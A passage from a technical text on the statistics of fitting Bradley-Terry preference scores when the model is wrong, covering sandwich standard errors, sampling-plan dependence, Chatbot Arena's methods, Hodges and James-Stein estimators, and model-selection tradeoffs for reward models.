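As before, the inverses apply to score differences. Statisticians call $J^{-1}KJ^{-1}$ the sandwich covariance. An analyst estimates it by using the observed curvature for $J$ and the average of the squared gradients for $K$. The formula in the previous section for rankings split into pairs has the same form. In that case the pair probabilities were correct, but the pairs were not independent, as the likelihood required.

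In a correct model $J=K$, and the sandwich collapses to the inverse information. The equality comes from the fact that a model's probabilities sum to one. Differentiating $\sum_y q_\theta(y)=1$ twice gives

$$\sum_y q_\theta(y)\big[\nabla^2\log q_\theta(y)+\nabla\log q_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log q_\theta(y)^\top\big]=0,$$

so the two terms cancel on average when the average uses the model's own probabilities. When the data follow some other distribution, the average uses different weights, and the terms need not cancel.

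For a Bradley-Terry judgment the size of the failure is easy to find. Let $Y$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $i$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $s_i-s_j$ is $Y-q$, with expected square $p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$, while the curvature is $q(1-q)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$p(1-p)+(p-q)^2-q(1-q)=(p-q)(1-2q).$$

Suppose $i$ is the option with the higher fitted score, so that $q>1/2$. The difference is negative if the fit understates how often $i$ wins, because judgments on that pair are then more predictable than the fitted probability implies. It is positive if the fit overstates how often $i$ wins, and both cases occur in the example.

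| Pair | True $p$ | Fitted $q$ | Curvature | Expected squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.6 | 0.681 | 0.2174 | 0.2465 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.6 | 0.681 | 0.2174 | 0.2465 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.9 | 0.819 | 0.1480 | 0.0965 |

Now consider two contrasts: the gap $u=s_1-s_3$, and $w=s_1-2s_2+s_3$, which measures whether option 2 sits halfway between the others. In these coordinates $s_1-s_2=(u+w)/2$ and $s_2-s_3=(u-w)/2$, and the symmetry of the example removes the cross terms from both $J$ and $K$. If $a$ is the table's entry for an adjacent pair and $b$ its entry for the pair 1 and 3, the matrices have diagonal entries $(a/2+b)/3$ for $u$ and $a/6$ for $w$. The ratio of sandwich variance to model-based variance is then just $K/J$ for each contrast:

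$$u:\ \frac{0.2465/2+0.0965}{0.2174/2+0.1480}=\frac{0.2197}{0.2567}\approx0.86,\qquad w:\ \frac{0.2465}{0.2174}\approx1.13.$$

The usual standard error is about 8% too large for the gap between options 1 and 3 and about 6% too small for the position of option 2. Misspecification therefore does not always make standard errors too small.

Discrepancies can be much larger in other models. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show that for least-squares regression the ratio of the sandwich variance to the usual variance can in principle take any value from zero to infinity. They also fit an ordinary regression to data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The sandwich standard error was 0.58 times the usual one for median income and 1.84 times for the share of industrial buildings. Using the sandwich error lowered the t-value for industrial buildings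 from 2.8 to 1.5.

### Random pairs and fixed pairs

The term $(p-q)^2$ in the filling arises because the plan draws pairs at random, not because annotators are noisy. With 252 random judgments on three pairs, the count for any one pair typically differs from 84 by seven or eight, and each imbalance pulls the estimates towards the log-odds of whichever pair came up more often. When the model is correct, all pairs imply the same scores, so the pull is zero on average. Buja and colleagues call the general phenomenon a conspiracy between nonlinearity and random regressors, and show that it makes regression slopes vary from sample to sample even when the outcomes contain no noise.

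Giving every pair exactly the same number of judgments removes that term. The squared-gradient entries drop to $p(1-p)$ (0.24 and 0.09), and the ratios become 0.82 for $u$ and 1.10 for $w$. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng study the regression version, in which the analyst wants the best approximation for the regressor values actually in the sample, and find a large-sample variance generally smaller than White's. So an analyst who applies the standard sandwich formula to a balanced design will report intervals somewhat too wide.

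Comparing the two kinds of standard error can also check the model, and White proposed formal tests of this sort. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, urge researchers to treat a divergence as a warning about the whole specification. With preference data, however, the check can miss a wrong model, because the difference $(p-q)(1-2q)$ is zero when $q=1/2$. If preferences run in a perfectly symmetric cycle, all fitted scores are equal and the two variances agree exactly, although the model gets every pair wrong.

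### The sampling plan is part of the target

If the model is correct, a single vector of scores minimises the divergence for every pair at once, so the shares $\mu_{ij}$ in the definition of $s^*$ do not affect the limit. If it is wrong, they determine how the errors are spread over the pairs. In the example, suppose annotators see the pair 1 and 3 at a different rate from the two adjacent pairs.

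| Judgments on (1,2) : (2,3) : (1,3) | Adjacent gap | Fitted 1 over 2 | Fitted 1 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 4 : 1 | 0.560 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.756 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 1 : 1 : 4 | 0.949 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| True probabilities | | 0.60 | 0.90 |

No one's preferences change across the first three rows. As the share of comparisons between options 1 and 3 rises from almost none to almost all, the fitted gap between those options rises from 0.81 to 2.20.

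The sampling plan can change which option gets the highest score. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.55 and option 3 with probability 0.6, and option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.8. Under equal sampling, option 2 scores highest because its expected wins are $0.45+0.8=1.25$, against 1.15 for option 1. If options 1 and 2 had equal scores, the fitted probabilities would be 0.5 between them and 0.7 for each against option 3. Option 1 would then do 0.05 better than fitted against option 2 and 0.1 worse than fitted against option 3. These deviations cancel when annotators see the pair 1 and 2 exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, and option 1 scores highest when they see it more often than that. Efficient plans often concentrate on close contests, which favors option 1 in this example.

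Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, call a quantity well specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the regressors, which in preference data is the sampling plan. This definition is useful because one score difference can be well specified while another in the same fit is not. If annotators compare a fourth option only with option 3, the score equation for option 4 has a single term. The fitted score difference between options 4 and 3 then equals the true log-odds for that pair, regardless of how often annotators compare the other pairs.

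For a reward model, the sampling plan includes the distribution of prompts and the language model that produced the candidate answers. A larger network does not remove the problem. It can represent more reward functions $r(x,y)$, but each one implies that, for any three answers A, B and C to the same prompt, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If the true log-odds do not add in this way, even the best reward function in an unlimited class can only approximate them, and which function fits best depends on which answers developers chose to compare.

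### The optimality that survives

White's theory gives the variance of maximum likelihood around $s^*$ but does not show whether another method could estimate $s^*$ more precisely. Duchi and Ruan (2016), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Stochastic Optimization*, answer this question for a wide class of problems in which the analyst knows a convex loss but not the distribution of the data, and wants to find the minimiser of the expected loss. Their examples include logistic regression, which covers Bradley-Terry fitting when one score is fixed at zero, the comparisons connect all the options, and the pair probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

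Their lower bound has the same form as the local asymptotic minimax theorem in the previous section, but with a larger neighbourhood. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution of a single observation, meaning a pair together with its outcome. The competing distributions $P$ are all those within a divergence $c/N$ of $P_0$, whether or not any Bradley-Terry model contains them. Each has its own pseudo-true parameter $s^*(P)$. For any estimators $\hat s_N$ and any symmetric loss $\mathcal L$ whose sublevel sets are convex,

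$$\liminf_{c\to\infty}\ \liminf_{N\to\infty}\ \sup_{P:\,D(P\|P_0)\le c/N}\mathbb E_P\Big[\mathcal L\big(\sqrt N(\hat s_N-s^*(P))\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[\mathcal L(Z)],\quad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,J^{-1}KJ^{-1}).$$

The proof reduces this large family to its hardest finite-dimensional subfamily, which Duchi and Ruan construct by slightly reweighting the possible observations in proportion to the gradient of the loss at the minimiser. Among small changes to the data distribution that are equally hard to detect, these move the minimiser most. Minimising the average loss over the sample attains the bound. In preference learning the loss is the negative log-likelihood, so maximum likelihood is locally asymptotically minimax for the pseudo-true parameter.

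The theorem treats the whole distribution as unknown, including how often each pair comes up. A developer who has set the sampling plan knows these frequencies and can do slightly better by computing each pair's observed win share and solving the population score equations with the known $\mu_{ij}$. For the gap between options 1 and 3, this lowers the ratio from 0.86 to 0.82, even when the pairs are random. The reduction is about 4% of the variance, so it matters more for the wording of the optimality claim than for practice.

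This result is easy to confuse with efficiency in the correct model, partly because the two bounds are equal when the Bradley-Terry model is true, in which case $J=K$. The classical theorems consider only nearby Bradley-Terry distributions, for which the score difference, the true log-odds and the Kullback-Leibler projection are all the same number. This result allows nearby distributions of any kind, for which these quantities can differ, and each has its own bound.

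For example, take the three equally good options from the previous section. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, the bound for the pseudo-true score difference between A and B is still $8/(3n)$, but the bound for their true log-odds rises to $4/n$, the variance of direct comparison. Maximum likelihood has a smaller variance than $4/n$ only because it estimates the pseudo-true score difference, which equals the true log-odds when the options are equally good but can differ from them when preferences change slightly.

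Ranking maximum likelihood and the spectral estimator by variance makes sense when the model is correct, because both converge to the same scores. When the model is wrong, they can converge to different scores. In the example with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the estimated gap between options 1 and 3 converges to 1.51 under maximum likelihood and 1.58 under the spectral method. Maximum likelihood makes the two adjacent gaps equal in the limit, while the spectral estimates converge to 0.65 and 0.93. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on which quantity one wants to estimate. *Part II* of Buja and colleagues makes the same point about the mean and the median, which estimate the same parameter in a normal model but generally estimate different quantities.

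The theorem also does not cover latent utility, the strength of preference that is supposed to lie behind the choices. Suppose the utility gap between two options is 3, and annotators follow the logistic curve except that one answer in ten is a coin flip. The pair probability is then $0.9\,\sigma(3)+0.05\approx0.907$, and the fitted gap converges to 2.28. With only two options, the Bradley-Terry model reproduces the data perfectly, so no test could reveal a problem. Maximum likelihood is the best large-sample way to estimate 2.28, but it is not consistent for the true utility gap of 3.

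### Chatbot Arena

One widely used ranking of language models explicitly relies on this theory. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a user types any prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for one. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The paper defines the coefficients as the scores that minimise expected cross-entropy, which is the negative of $L$ above, without assuming that any set of scores generated the votes. It cites Huber and White for the claim that the estimates remain asymptotically normal.

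Chiang and colleagues also state that their coefficients refer to a sampling plan that gives every pair equal weight. The site shows some pairs more often than others, because votes on closely matched models are more informative, so they weight each vote by the inverse of the probability with which the site chose that pair. In the three-option example, inverse weighting under the 4 : 4 : 1 plan brings the adjacent gap back from 0.560 to 0.756. However, the few votes on options 1 and 3 now count heavily, so the variance of the estimated gap between those options is about $17.4/N$, compared with $10.0/N$ if the plan had been equal from the start.

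For error bars, the researchers compared the sandwich with a bootstrap, which refits the scores to resampled votes. In a replay of 213,576 votes, the two were often indistinguishable, and the researchers chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. They also checked by simulation that the intervals contain the right value as often as they should. But they drew the simulated votes from Bradley-Terry models, so only theory supports the intervals when the model is misspecified, which is the case the sandwich is designed for.

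In an appendix, Chiang and colleagues propose a score that does not assume a logistic model. They choose one language model as a reference. To score another, they add up the log-odds along every route that starts at the reference, passes once through each of the remaining models and ends at the one being scored, then average the totals. Most steps cancel because each appears as often in one direction as in the other, which leaves an average over two-step routes from the reference to an intermediate model and then to the model being scored. If log-odds add, every route gives the same total and the result is the ordinary Bradley-Terry score. Otherwise, the score is still well defined, and it is a smooth function of the pair probabilities, so confidence intervals follow directly.

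This quantity is well defined but not natural, because when the model is wrong it depends on an arbitrary choice of reference option. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the formula gives adjacent gaps of 1.10 and 0.41 with option 1 as the reference, and 0.41 and 1.10 with option 3. If the model were correct, the choice would not matter. With fifty models it matters much less, since the reference enters each score with a weight of about 1/49. Even so, dropping the parametric assumption makes the error bars valid without settling which target to estimate.

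The stated target specifies the pairs but not the prompts or the voters. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge responses to 30 prompts from each of several topics. An older GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python and on 53% of prompts asking for film recommendations. A coefficient that pools these topics therefore depends on the mix of prompts users type, and they expect those users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

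### Freedman's objection

David Freedman's *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009) argues against this repair. If the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance, but the parameters are probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". The sandwich also ignores bias, though a reader who sees a robust standard error may assume that bias has been dealt with. King and Roberts add that if misspecification is bad enough to change the standard errors, it is very optimistic to assume that it has biased nothing else.

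The example supports Freedman's argument. With 10,000 judgments per pair, the model-based standard error of the gap between options 1 and 3 is 0.020 and the sandwich standard error is 0.018. Switching to the sandwich standard error is correct, but it changes the standard error by only 0.002, while the fitted gap is 0.68 below the true log-odds, or about 37 standard errors. An interval of 1.51 ± 0.04 has its stated coverage for the pseudo-true gap but is far from the true log-odds of 2.20.

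Buja and colleagues agree that the parameters change their meaning, and argue that they should therefore be defined properly. In *Part II* they separate the question of whether a quantity exists for every distribution of the data from the question of whether it is worth knowing for the distribution at hand. A regression slope fitted to a curved relationship is still the slope of the best-fitting line, and people use such slopes sensibly as long as they understand this. On this view, Freedman's exception for descriptive statistics covers most of what an analyst needs, provided the report states the projection and the distribution over which it is taken.

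The reply works fairly well for a leaderboard that gives every pair equal weight. The score equations then put the fitted scores in the same order as the models' average win rates (their Borda counts), because a model's expected number of wins under the fit rises with its score. A reader can therefore interpret the ranking without believing the Bradley-Terry model. The sizes of the gaps between scores have no such independent meaning, and converting a gap into the probability that one model beats another relies on the false assumption again. The directly estimated win rates, which Chiang and colleagues also compute, are the right source for that probability.

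A reward model is harder to defend in this way. Its users need more than a ranking, because the KL-penalised policy weights an answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and so depends on the sizes of reward differences. Developers also rarely state a target distribution over pairs of answers. The fitted reward is a projection under the distribution of the annotated pairs, which nobody chose as the target. Those pairs come from whichever models were generating text during annotation, and the policy trained on the reward will produce other answers.

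## Superefficiency and small departures from the model

How much bias matters depends on its size relative to random error. In the previous section's example, the bias was about 37 standard errors. With a smaller departure from the model or fewer judgments, the bias can be smaller than the random error, and a slightly wrong model can then give a more accurate estimate than a correct model with more parameters. The theory of when this happens is closely related to a puzzle about correct models. Joseph Hodges raised that puzzle in 1951 with an estimator that seems to beat maximum likelihood.

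### Hodges' estimator

Suppose we have $N$ independent observations from a Gaussian with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance one. The maximum likelihood estimate is the sample mean $\bar x$. Its scaled risk, meaning $N$ times its mean squared error, is 1 for every $\theta$, which is also the inverse-information variance. Hodges' estimator leaves $\bar x$ alone when it is far from zero and shrinks it when it is close:

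$$T_N=\begin{cases}\bar x & \text{if } |\bar x|>N^{-1/4},\\ \tfrac12\,\bar x & \text{if } |\bar x|\le N^{-1/4}.\end{cases}$$

The factor of one half could be any number strictly between $-1$ and 1, including zero, but the cutoff must shrink to zero more slowly than the standard error $N^{-1/2}$, as $N^{-1/4}$ does. If $\theta=0$, the sample mean almost always falls inside the cutoff, so $T_N$ halves it and the limiting variance is 1/4. If $\theta$ has any other fixed value, the sample mean eventually falls outside the cutoff, and the limiting variance is 1. At each fixed $\theta$, the estimator's limiting variance is therefore no larger than that of maximum likelihood, and at zero it is a quarter as large.

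Vos (2026), in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*, computes the exact risk at finite sample sizes. The values at zero below come from the same formulas.

| Observations | Scaled risk at $\theta=0$ | Largest scaled risk | Where the largest risk occurs | Scaled risk of the sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 2.5 | $\theta\approx\pm0.32$ | 1 |
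| 1,000 | 0.25 | 6.0 | $\theta\approx\pm0.16$ | 1 |

As the sample grows, the peak moves towards zero and gets higher without bound. Any fixed nonzero $\theta$ is eventually outside the bad region, so the limit at each fixed $\theta$ does not show the problem.

The local parameters $\theta=h/\sqrt N$ do show it. With such a $\theta$ the sample mean still falls inside the cutoff with probability approaching one, so the estimator halves it, and

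$$\sqrt N\,(T_N-\theta)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathcal N\!\big(-\tfrac h2,\ \tfrac14\big).$$

The limiting distribution depends on $h$, so the estimator is not regular and the convolution theorem does not apply to it. Its scaled risk near zero is $(1+h^2)/4$, which exceeds 1 when the true mean is more than about 1.7 standard errors from zero.

Vos argues that the small variance at zero is not a real gain, because Hodges' estimator also responds less to changes in the true mean there. Near zero, a small change in the true mean moves the estimator's average half as much as it moves the average of $\bar x$, and the estimator's standard deviation is halved too. If efficiency is measured as the squared response divided by the variance, the estimator is 98% efficient at zero with 100 observations and never more than 100% efficient. Someone who knew the rule could recover $\bar x$ exactly from $T_N$,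 because the shrunken and unshrunken values never overlap.

### What "no estimator does better" can mean

The idea behind Hodges' estimator goes back to at least 1930. Vovk (2009), in *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability*, quotes a letter from that year in which Harold Hotelling pointed out to Ronald Fisher that someone who knew the true value could design an estimator with arbitrarily small variance, and that someone could also happen to use that estimator without knowing the value. The simplest such estimator ignores the data and always reports, say, 3. It has no error if the true value is 3 and is inconsistent otherwise. Hodges' estimator is consistent whatever the true value is.

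Fisher's claim that no estimator has a smaller limiting variance than maximum likelihood is therefore false if it covers all estimators at all parameter values. Vovk describes three ways to repair it.

The first is to restrict which estimators are compared. The convolution theorem does this by admitting only regular estimators. Jacob Wolfowitz objected to careless versions of this approach, because any estimator can be made the best by excluding the better ones. Regularity is easier to defend than most restrictions because it concerns only changes in the truth that are too small to detect, but it excludes some useful methods, such as the James-Stein estimator discussed below.

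The second repair limits where superefficiency can occur. Lucien Le Cam announced in 1952 that, in a regular model with one parameter, the points of superefficiency form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, so a parameter drawn from any continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Wolfowitz found an error in Le Cam's published proof, and both Le Cam and Raghu Raj Bahadur later gave correct ones. Vovk proves that an estimator a computer can carry out is superefficient only at parameter values a computer can calculate to any precision, so it has at most countably many points of superefficiency.

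The third repair is to judge an estimator at a point by its worst performance nearby. The local asymptotic minimax theorem does this, and it applies to every estimator, including Hodges'. The largest scaled risk of Hodges' estimator within $c/\sqrt N$ of zero approaches a limit of at least $(1+c^2)/4$, which is far above the bound of 1 when $c$ is large.

"No estimator does better than maximum likelihood" is a theorem if it means that no regular estimator does better, or that no estimator has a smaller local worst-case risk. Vovk notes that the worst-case reading is less convincing when it is reasonable to give one particular value a positive prior probability, as when a treatment may have exactly no effect. The same question arises for the Bradley-Terry model, because the sets of pair probabilities that satisfy it exactly have measure zero among all possible sets for three or more options.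 An analyst who thinks that log-odds might add exactly has a reason to favour those sets, but it is hard to see why human preferences would fit the model exactly, although they may come close.

### James-Stein and shrunken rewards

Hodges' estimator pays for its gain at one point with losses nearby. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that with three or more parameters there need not be any such losses in total squared error. Let $x$ be a vector of $d\ge3$ independent Gaussian estimates with unknown means $\mu$ and a known common variance $v$. The estimator that Stein and Willard James published in 1961 is

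$$\hat\mu=\Big(1-\frac{(d-2)\,v}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x .$$

Its expected squared error, summed over the $d$ parameters, is below $dv$ for every $\mu$, and is only $2v$ if all the means are zero. The error approaches $dv$ as the means move away from zero, so the worst case over all $\mu$ is the same as for $x$ itself. This is consistent with the minimax theorem. Maximum likelihood attains the best possible worst case, but another estimator can have the same worst case and do better at every point.

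Large-sample estimation behaves like this Gaussian problem, so the result also holds for Bradley-Terry scores near a chosen shrinkage point. The optimality theorems are therefore no argument against shrinking reward estimates, even if the preference model is correct. But the guarantee covers only the sum of the squared errors, not the error for any one answer.

Suppose 99 of 100 options are equally good and the remaining one is better, with a score ten standard errors above the average. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the difference in log-odds is small, the errors of the centred scores behave approximately as in the Gaussian case with $d=99$. James-Stein shrinkage towards equal scores roughly halves the total squared error, from $99v$ to about $51v$. But it also pulls the best option's score about halfway to the average, which multiplies that option's squared error by about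 25. Someone who uses the scores to find and favour the best option might therefore prefer not to shrink them.

The ranking usually does not change, because the same factor multiplies every score. In the KL-penalised policy, a shrinkage factor $a$ turns the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ into $e^{ar/\beta}$, which is equivalent to increasing $\beta$ to $\beta/a$. In the example, this amounts to roughly doubling the penalty.

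Developers usually shrink rewards in other ways, such as penalties on the weights or early stopping. These may well reduce error too, but the James-Stein guarantee does not apply to them. For example, if a penalty of fixed strength halves every score, the error grows without limit as the true scores spread out. James-Stein avoids this because it shrinks less when the observed scores are far apart.

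### A small cycle among three options

Now let the Bradley-Terry model itself be slightly wrong. Annotators make $n$ judgments on each pair of three nearly equal options. Write $\lambda_{AB}$ for the true log-odds of preferring A to B, and add the log-odds around the cycle:

$$k=\lambda_{AB}+\lambda_{BC}+\lambda_{CA}.$$

The model is correct exactly when $k=0$. The target here is the true log-odds $\lambda_{AB}$. As in the earlier three-option example, the saturated estimate has variance $4/n$, and the Bradley-Terry estimate averages the direct and indirect log-odds:

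$$\tfrac23\hat\lambda_{AB}-\tfrac13\big(\hat\lambda_{BC}+\hat\lambda_{CA}\big)=\hat\lambda_{AB}-\tfrac13\hat k .$$

Its bias is $-k/3$ and its variance is $8/(3n)$. The mean squared errors are therefore

$$\text{Bradley-Terry: }\ \frac{8}{3n}+\frac{k^2}{9},\qquad\qquad \text{saturated: }\ \frac4n .$$

The Bradley-Terry estimate is more accurate when $k^2/9<4/(3n)$, that is, when $|k|<\sqrt{12/n}$. This threshold is the standard error of $\hat k$, which is the sum of three independent log-odds with variance $4/n$ each. So the Bradley-Terry model, although wrong, gives a more accurate estimate as long as the cycle is smaller than one standard error of its estimate.

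With 300 judgments per pair, the limit is $|k|=0.2$. If the cycle is spread evenly over the three pairs, each log-odds is about 0.067, so people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A each about 51.7% of the time. A test of $k=0$ at the 5% level would reject only about 17% of the time. The model could therefore pass a standard test even when its estimates are less accurate than direct comparison.

If $t$ is the cycle's size in standard errors, the squared error of the Bradley-Terry estimate is $(2+t^2)/3$ times that of the saturated estimate. Bradley-Terry therefore reduces the squared error by at most a third, when there is no cycle, but doubles it when the cycle is two standard errors and multiplies it by nine when the cycle is five.

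### Local misspecification

The comparison above depends on $k$ being of the same order as $1/\sqrt n$. If $k$ stayed fixed while $n$ went to infinity, the squared bias would swamp the variance and the limit would only show that the saturated model wins. Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Frequentist model average estimators*, built a general large-sample theory for the estimators that result when an analyst selects a model or averages over several. It compares a narrow model with a wider one that has extra parameters $\gamma$. The narrow model fixes these at $\gamma_0$, while their true value is

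$$\gamma=\gamma_0+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt n}.$$

Squared bias and variance then both shrink like $1/n$, and their ratio has a useful limit. For three options, the narrow model is Bradley-Terry, the wide one is saturated, and $\gamma$ is the cycle sum $k$, with $\gamma_0=0$. The shrinking departure is a device for approximating what happens at the developer's actual sample size, not an assumption that people's preferences become more consistent as the developer collects more data. Kaido's *Discussion* contrasts this local framework with a global one in which the departure is fixed, as in the previous section.

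The theory gives the same one-standard-error rule for any narrow model with a single extra parameter. As *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) shows, the limit depends only on the Fisher information of the wide model, computed as if the narrow model were true, and not on the quantity being estimated. For the three options it is easy to see why, even if they are not equally good or annotators compare some pairs more often. Let $r_e$ be the variance of the direct log-odds for pair $e$, and $R$ the sum of the three variances, which is the variance of $\hat k$. The Bradley-Terry fit removes the fraction $r_e/R$ of the observed cycle from that pair, so

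$$\text{squared bias}=\Big(\frac{r_e}{R}\Big)^2k^2,\qquad \text{variance saved}=\Big(\frac{r_e}{R}\Big)^2R .$$

The fraction cancels, so the condition is $k^2<R$ for every pair. With more than three options there are several independent cycles, so the answer depends on the target. The general condition in *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) compares the combination of departures that biases the target with the standard error of that combination.

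In practice $k$ is unknown. On average, $\hat k^2$ exceeds $k^2$ by the variance of $\hat k$, which is $12/n$, so a natural estimate of $k^2$ is $\hat k^2-12/n$. With this estimate, the rule selects the Bradley-Terry model when $\hat k^2<24/n$, or when the observed cycle is below $\sqrt2$ standard errors. The focused information criterion, a method of choosing the model that best estimates a given target, uses the same cutoff. When the true $k$ is exactly one standard error, the two models are equally accurate, and the criterion selects Bradley-Terry about 65% of the time.

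More data do not make this choice more reliable at the boundary, because the cycle size at which the preferred model changes shrinks at the same rate as the standard error of $\hat k$ as $n$ grows. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, point out that under local misspecification no method can consistently estimate the bias of the narrow estimate, measured in standard errors.

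### Testing first and estimating afterwards

An analyst might instead test whether $k=0$, use Bradley-Terry if the test does not reject, and use the saturated model if it does. Let $\tilde k$ be zero in the first case and $\hat k$ in the second. The final estimate of $\lambda_{AB}$ is then the Bradley-Terry estimate plus $\tilde k/3$.

If the test's cutoff, measured in standard errors, grows slowly with the sample size, the test is consistent, meaning that it selects the right model with probability approaching one whether $k$ is zero or some fixed nonzero number. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for example, rejects the smaller model here when $|\hat k|$ exceeds $\sqrt{\log(3n)}$ standard errors. With such a cutoff, $\tilde k$ is exactly a Hodges estimator of $k$ that replaces small values with zero instead of halving them. Wu and Zhou (2019), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and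 Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, state the general conditions for this, which are that the cutoff for $|\hat k|$ itself must go to zero but be of larger order than the standard error.

The resulting estimate of $\lambda_{AB}$ has limiting variance $8/(3n)$ if $k=0$ and $4/n$ otherwise. It appears to gain the full benefit of the Bradley-Terry model when the model is right, without losing accuracy when it is wrong. But Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, prove that the worst-case scaled risk of every such procedure grows without limit.

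Suppose the true cycle is $s$ standard errors, for some fixed $s$. The distribution of the data is then so close to the distribution for $k=0$ that any event whose probability tends to zero under one also has probability tending to zero under the other. A consistent test selects Bradley-Terry with probability approaching one when $k=0$, so it also does so here. The estimate then has the Bradley-Terry error, which is $(2+s^2)/3$ times the saturated error. This ratio has no upper bound, because $s$ can be arbitrarily large.

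The table gives the mean squared error for $\lambda_{AB}$ as a multiple of the saturated model's, with 300 judgments per pair. It uses the large-sample Gaussian approximation.

| Cycle sum $k$ | Win rate on each pair | Chance that a 5% test rejects | Bradley-Terry | 5% test, then estimate | BIC, then estimate | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
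| 0.2 | 51.7% | 17% | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 53.3% | 52% | 2.00 | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 55.0% | 85% | 3.67 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 58.3% | >99% | 9.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

Testing protects against large cycles but does badly with moderate ones, which the test often misses. BIC's worst multiple is about 2.0 with 300 judgments per pair and 2.8 with 30,000. An ordinary 5% test uses the same cutoff at every sample size, so it is not consistent, but its worst multiple stays at about 1.5.

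The last column follows Armstrong and colleagues, who study how to combine a precise but possibly biased estimate with a noisier unbiased one. They compare each method with an oracle that knows a bound on the bias, and look for the method with the smallest worst-case percentage loss against the oracle. The best method has no simple formula, but a soft threshold comes close. It sets $\tilde k$ to zero when $\hat k$ is within $\tau$ standard errors of zero, and otherwise moves $\hat k$ towards zero by $\tau$ standard errors, so there is no jump at the cutoff. They approximate the threshold by $\tau=0.45-0.24\ln(\text{variance ratio})$. The Bradley-Terry variance is two thirds of the saturated one, so $\tau\approx0.55$, much lower than the usual 1.96. This method reduces the squared error by about a fifth if there is no cycle and never increases it by more than about a tenth.

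James-Stein shrinkage cannot be used here because it needs at least three independent cycles, and three options have only one. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about any single target.

They illustrate the difference with a study of how newspapers affected turnout in American presidential elections. The restricted model gave an estimate of 0.26 percentage points per additional newspaper, with a standard error of 0.09, and the less restrictive model gave 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14. A 5% test does not reject the restriction, so a researcher who tests first would report 0.26, whereas the soft-threshold estimate is 0.36.

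Confidence intervals are harder to repair. In that example, a nominal 95% interval that depends on the outcome of the test contains the truth only 67% of the time in the worst case. Hjort and Claeskens warn that intervals also contain the truth too rarely when analysts treat a selected model as if they had chosen it in advance. Armstrong and colleagues cite a proof that any interval valid for every size of bias must be almost as long on average as the interval around the unrestricted estimate, even when the bias is zero. For three nearly equal options, the Bradley-Terry interval is 18% shorter than the saturated one, but an analyst can justify using it only by assuming a limit on the size of the cycle, not by running a test.

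### Many options, and the power to detect a wrong model

With more options the Bradley-Terry model saves more variance, and so it can tolerate larger errors. Suppose annotators compare all pairs of $M$ nearly equal options $n$ times each. Let $d$ be the part of one pair's log-odds that no scores can reproduce, its share of the cyclic component. The Bradley-Terry estimate of that pair's log-odds is more accurate than the direct one when

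$$d^2<\frac4n\Big(1-\frac2M\Big).$$

For three options, $d=k/3$, which gives the earlier rule. For a hundred options, the limit on $|d|$ is almost the full standard error of a direct comparison, $2/\sqrt n$. With ten judgments per pair, this is about 0.63, so the model could estimate a 65% preference when the true preference is even and still be as accurate as ten direct judgments. This is a good argument for using the Bradley-Terry model when judgments are scarce, and it does not require the model to be true.

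Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, determine up to constant factors how large a departure from the model must be before a test can reliably detect it. They measure the departure by the root-mean-square difference between the true pair probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. In the notation used here, the smallest detectable departure is of order $1/\sqrt{Mn}$. They prove that their test achieves this rate on comparison graphs that are well connected and fairly even, and that no test can improve on it when annotators compare every pair.

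Their test uses the fact that, if the model is correct, $(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j})\,p_{ij}=e^{s_i}$ for every pair. They estimate each $e^{s_i}$ with the spectral method and add up the squared differences between the two sides of this equation, correcting for the noise that squaring adds. The correction requires at least two judgments per pair, and two can be sufficient if there are enough options, because the test pools weak evidence from many pairs.

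The smallest detectable departure thus shrinks as options are added, while the largest harmless departure remains of order $1/\sqrt n$. With three options, departures become harmful before a test is likely to detect them, but with many options, a test is likely to detect them while they are still harmless. For example, suppose there are 100 options with 300 judgments per pair, and the typical $d$ is 0.058, which is half the standard error of a direct comparison and changes a win rate by about 1.4 percentage points. A test that pools all the cycles would almost certainly reject the Bradley-Terry model, yet the model's total squared error over the 4,950 log-odds is only about 27% of the saturated model's. A rejection shows that the model is false, but is not in itself a reason to prefer the saturated estimates.

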